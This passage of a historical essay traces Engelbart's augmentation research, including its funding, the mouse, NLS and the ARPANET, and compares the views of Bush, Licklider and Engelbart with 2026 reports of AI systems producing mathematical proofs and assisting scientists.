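By Engelbart's account, Licklider was only one cause, because SRI also obstructed the program in ways unrelated to the distant computer. He told the Stanford Oral History Project that his managers at SRI put John Wensley in charge of the project and allowed Engelbart to talk to the team only when his own manager was in the room. Wensley made users type "DELETE WORD" in full, as in an ordinary programming language. Engelbart wanted them to type just D and W, because a user who could see the result at once would notice any mistake.

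Afterwards Licklider offered less money but more freedom. Engelbart could have his own machine, but he would have to pay for it out of a grant that was only large enough to cover himself and one or two others. Then Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA headquarters whom Engelbart had approached months earlier, telephoned with an offer of $80,000. Taylor had agreed to fund work that NASA's Langley Research Center wanted, on condition that Langley passed this extra sum to Engelbart. Together the two grants paid for a new start at SRI.

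Licklider and Engelbart remembered the program's funding differently. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that Engelbart had been working "on a shoestring, and we funded him pretty well". Engelbart said that NASA's offer had saved his program from extinction. Both could be right, since ARPA's first contract was large compared with Engelbart's earlier funding, but its second offer was too small to support a laboratory.

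Some accounts credit Taylor with starting ARPA's support, probably because he later moved to ARPA and ran IPTO. The Doug Engelbart Institute says Ivan Sutherland, working under Licklider, helped arrange the grant. That can't be true of the first contract, because Sutherland was still at MIT in early 1963 and joined IPTO in 1964 as Licklider's successor. Engelbart credited Sutherland, Taylor and Larry Roberts, who headed the office in turn, with increasing the support that Licklider had begun.

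### The mouse, NLS and the 1968 demonstration

NASA also paid for the experiments that made the mouse famous, in which Engelbart's group compared devices for pointing at text on a screen. Bill English, the engineer who ran the tests, built the first mouse from Engelbart's sketches and compared it with the other devices on tasks similar to everyday writing and editing. He counted errors and measured the time people took to correct them. The mouse was the fastest and most accurate. The group left the other devices attached for some months, then removed them because everybody chose the mouse.

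Licklider was less impressed. At SDC he had seen an experimental desk that recognized proofreaders' marks drawn with a light pen, and he told Aspray and Norberg that this was better than any editing he had seen with a mouse. He conceded that users had to turn off the lights to see the display, but then couldn't read the book they were working from.

The group became the Augmentation Research Center (ARC). Its main product was NLS, the oN-Line System, in which people could write, restructure and link documents, manage projects and develop software. By 1968 NLS ran on an SDS 940, a time-sharing computer that served Engelbart's office and six to ten other workstations. The 940 was the commercial version of a machine that Berkeley researchers had adapted for time-sharing with ARPA's money. Engelbart did benefit from Licklider's investment in time-sharing, once the technology worked and the computer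 was in his own building.

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco. He worked from the stage for 90 minutes, with his screen projected 20 feet wide and his face or hands sometimes shown beside the text. Two microwave links carried pictures from the laboratory about 30 miles away, where a colleague worked on the same display with him. He had spent research money on a show that might have failed, and he said his contacts at ARPA and NASA had in effect told him, "Don't tell me!" The audience gave him a standing ovation, but people did not take up augmentation everywhere afterward, as he had expected them to.

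### The network and the loss of support

He saw another opportunity in the ARPANET, the computer network that ARPA began planning in the mid-1960s. In 1967 he volunteered to run its Network Information Center, which would collect technical documents and help people use the network. Accounts of his first reaction conflict. Christina Engelbart writes that he was thrilled, but Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, quote him as wondering at first why anyone would want such a network and changing his mind later. ARC became the network's second site, after the University of California, Los Angeles.

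Engelbart hoped that people who came to the center for information would go on to use NLS for their own work, but most wanted a library. NLS had an electronic mail system and a permanent, numbered record of messages called the Journal, but other sites already had simpler mail programs that met their needs. Bardini and Friedewald quote a memo of January 1972 in which Richard Watson, a member of ARC, reported that ARC and its information center were "somewhat of a joke" at a network meeting. Watson wrote in 1973 that the staff often saw users' needs in terms of what NLS could do, and that constant changes for research made it hard to run a stable service. He also complained that ARPA had given them little guidance. Several of NLS's builders had by then left for Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto.

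These memos are good evidence because the staff wrote them at the time, for one another. Bardini and Friedewald also describe a crisis over personal-development seminars that some of the staff attended, but for much of that story they rely on a former member's lightly fictionalized account.

Accounts differ on when ARPA stopped funding Engelbart's program. Bardini and Friedewald say it stopped in 1974. Engelbart said in 1986 that ARPA and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center gave significant support until 1977, although from 1974 more of it went to applications and goals that other organizations had chosen. Both accounts could be right if ARPA stopped supporting augmentation research in 1974 and the later money paid for services and other people's projects. Engelbart said that work on his own strategy "virtually stopped".

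Licklider was back at IPTO by then. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, he returned in January 1974 to replace Roberts and stayed until 1975. He may have made the decision, accepted it or failed to prevent it, or Roberts may have made it before Licklider returned. Engelbart, Bardini and Friedewald do not connect Licklider with it, and in his 1988 interview Licklider discussed Engelbart only in relation to his own first term at IPTO.

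Licklider also had less freedom the second time. Telepolis reports that ARPA's director, George Heilmeier, took away much of IPTO's independence, pressed it to serve the military's immediate needs and chose Licklider's successor himself. That pressure could explain why nobody rescued ARC, but not why support changed in 1974, since Heilmeier became director in 1975.

In 1977 SRI sold the NLS business to Tymshare, a commercial time-sharing company in Cupertino, which renamed the system Augment. Engelbart moved to Tymshare with it. His biographical note gives January 1977 as the date of the move, while Christina Engelbart dates the transfer of his laboratory to 1978. Tymshare sold the software as part of its office automation services but, over his objections, ended the work on how people and organizations could change along with their tools.

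## Partners or replacements: how the answers differed, 1945 to 2026

Bush, Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart disagreed about which parts of thinking a machine could take over, and Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to end. Writers often describe the four as one line of thinkers who wanted computers to be partners to people rather than replacements, but that description fits none of them exactly.

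### Bush's line between creative and repetitive thought

In his 1945 essay, Bush wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute". But he thought machines could give powerful help with repetitive thought, in which he included any reasoning that "runs along an accepted groove" for a time, even formal logic. He thought engineers could easily build a machine from relay circuits that would take a set of premises and produce one conclusion after another, with no more slips than an adding machine. Some day, he wrote, people might "click off arguments" on a machine as confidently as they entered sales on a cash register.

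Bush left the choice of data, and of the process to apply to them, to the person. His ideal mathematician may be bad at arithmetic and even at calculus, but he needs skill in symbolic logic and an intuitive sense of which manipulations to carry out. He can leave the manipulations themselves to a machine, as a driver leaves moving the car to the engine.

Bush gave no reason why a machine could never learn to make such choices. He remarked only that arithmetic would not take scientists far in understanding the physical world, any more than the mathematics of probability would let someone grasp poker. Eleven years later, Ashby wanted to mechanize the ability that Bush had kept for people. He equated intelligence with appropriate selection and argued that people could build machines to amplify it, perhaps even a regulator with more than human capacity.

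Bush's machines would also have replaced some workers. He proposed connecting a stenotype to a device that responded to speech, so that authors could dictate without a stenographer. He thought a fast selecting machine with a microphone would "beat the usual file clerk". He meant his machines as partners for scientists, lawyers and doctors, who would then have needed fewer assistants.

### Licklider's interim

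Licklider said that symbiosis was probably a stage. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human. Herbert Gelernter's program for an IBM 704 was already proving theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, with similar mistakes. To avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The word "other" suggests that he counted himself as an enthusiast.

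Until then Licklider expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it. Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", so he was much less sure of the timing than of the order of events.

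Licklider put a similar limit on his division of labor between people and computers. He wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivation "at least in the early years", but he did not say who would do so afterwards.

While the symbiosis lasted, though, Licklider's computer was to be more of a partner than Engelbart's. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". Engelbart counted the computer among the artifacts in his H-LAM/T system and called it a "clerk".

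### Engelbart and artificial intelligence

Engelbart's clerk could do a great deal. In the fictional demonstration in his 1962 report, Joe wants a name and a definition for a new category. He starts a process in which the computer, as he puts it, is "in the executive seat". It shows him a statement with two adjectives and a line between them, and Joe answers by pointing his light pen at a place on the line. After a little over a minute of such questions, the computer displays:

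- two suggested names for the category
- a chain of associations to help Joe remember the new name
- the existing concepts closest to it in meaning
- a definition in a special formal language.

The clerk can also check a new statement for inconsistency and redundancy, or review a record of the work and pick out the human steps that contributed most and least. Joe considers it an intelligent helper, though much less intelligent than anyone the group would hire.

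Joe can still take the definition apart and try to improve it. Elsewhere in the report, Engelbart wrote that he was concerned with how effective the system was "in developing the human's comprehension and pursuing the human's goals". A machine might therefore direct even a sophisticated process, but the process had to serve a person's purpose and leave that person understanding more. An intelligent machine could meet this standard.

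Engelbart also saw value in AI research. In the program description he sent to Bush, he called it "perhaps the most useful work to guide our early activities", because AI researchers had developed ways of solving problems, although for "totally man-made systems". He cited Newell, Shaw and Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and listed AI among the useful backgrounds for his staff.

Engelbart objected to delaying work on augmentation systems. He argued in the report that researchers could begin building powerful ones before anyone learned how the mind works or how to make computers "more intelligent or bigger or faster". He expected machines to keep improving and wanted to build the improved machines into augmentation systems as they arrived.

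He made a related point in 1995 at a symposium on Bush's essay. According to the transcript, *Vannevar Bush Symposium 1995 Closing Panel*, he complained that the computer industry was still "automating what you used to do" instead of moving people to a new domain of high-performance work. He was discussing software that companies sold as easy to learn, not AI, but the complaint would apply equally to an AI system that did a familiar task faster without changing how its user worked.

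Historians have usually emphasized the difference between the two fields. The Computer History Museum describes a "stark contrast" between Engelbart and AI researchers who wanted to create another intelligence instead of improving human intelligence, and calls this an early fork in the road. Roland Berger's *Two computer scientists, two visions* presents McCarthy and Engelbart as rivals on opposite sides of Stanford, with McCarthy trying to design a thinking machine within a decade and Engelbart trying to extend the human mind. The journalist John Markoff and the philosopher Peter Skagestad have drawn similar contrasts.

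The contrast fairly describes the two fields' aims but exaggerates how separate their work was. Engelbart planned to use the list-processing techniques that Newell, Shaw and Simon had developed for their AI programs. He also cited another list-processing language, partly developed by Gelernter, whose geometry program Licklider had compared to high school students. ARPA funded both fields. Some of its AI money went to SRI itself, where researchers built the robot Shakey and where, according to a note on *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, AI was "a very hot topic". Licklider, who described himself as an AI enthusiast, gave Engelbart his first ARPA contract.

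### Who has the ideas in 2026

Licklider expected people to form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. In November 2026 three computer scientists reported an almost opposite arrangement in their work on the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of connections with the smallest total weight that joins every point in a network. Researchers had wanted for decades to solve it in time proportional to the size of the network. They already had a method that did so using random choices, but their best method without them was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it is almost constant.

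Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using the model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify the work, then simplify and clarify it. Aaronson quotes their statement in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and adds that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

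This reverses the part of Licklider's scheme in which people supplied the hypotheses and procedures. People still do the evaluation, as he expected. They also set the goal, since computer scientists had posed the problem long before.

Other researchers divided the work differently. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a related network problem, AI did some of the most creative work and some of the most clerical. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered a first version of the algorithm and a result on how hard the problem is. The authors simplified both, replaced one component of the algorithm and wrote the paper, which GPT-6 Astra proofread.

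*Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) came closer to what Licklider had in mind. Its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra", then checked that the content was correct and original.

All three papers are first-hand accounts from neighboring parts of one field, so they can't show how common each arrangement is. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed a broader sample of more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Licklider might have expected this, since he spent more time finding information than digesting it.

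The division of labor depended on the stage of the work. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Licklider had assigned evaluation to humans, so this too partly reversed the roles he proposed.

On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. Liao and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI or are paid by it, could see only the chats, so they couldn't tell whether a scientist who didn't follow up had accepted the answer or checked it in a laboratory or a library.

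### Testing, checking and understanding

Licklider had hoped that computers would take over the preparation that filled 85 percent of his thinking time. Many scientists now have that kind of help, and the delay has moved to other parts of their work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

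About 44 percent of them said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection. About 41 percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before.

Checking the output also takes up some of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than 1.75 hours.

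The scientists estimated all these figures themselves. Hall points out that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Many of the researchers also work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in showing that it speeds up science. But Google had little reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks, so the findings about them are more convincing than the estimates of hours saved.

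How hard it is to check an AI's work depends heavily on the field. A biologist checking an AI's prediction of a protein's function has to make the protein and test it in a living system, whereas a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules. Engelbart used similar reasoning when he recommended computer programmers as the first people to augment. He wrote that few complex solutions other than programs could be put so easily to the rigorous test of "Does it actually work?"

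A backlog also forces scientists to choose what to test. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble 2026), Codreanu says he is "bullish" about AI helping with this too, perhaps by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how much each of these matters. Ashby's amplifier ran into the same difficulty outside games and puzzles. About half of the surveyed scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas. The shift toward safer projects resembles what Engelbart complained about in 1995.

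None of these studies compares people working with AI against AI working alone, so they don't show how much the people add. In mathematics the human share can be very small. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a certain function of a table of numbers. Both proofs came with code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Aaronson wrote that this certified the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand. AI supplied the ideas, and software did the kind of checking that Khanna and his colleagues did themselves.

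By 2026, machines working alone were making the kind of advances that Licklider had expected from partnerships during the interim he predicted. In mathematics, that interim had begun to end about 60 years after his date for the start of symbiosis, well within his range of 10 to 500 years. Experimental science was further behind because people still had to run most of the experiments.

Engelbart wanted people to understand their problems as well as solve them, so a correct proof alone would not meet his standard. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 mathematics problems. The next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs so far.

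One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no practical algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than the standard method does. Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for as long as Aaronson had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help. She asked Astra for a reasonable statement of what one of its central constructions achieved, and Astra put one together from claims scattered across the paper. Joe used his clerk in much the same way, to ask questions about an argument too large to hold in his head.
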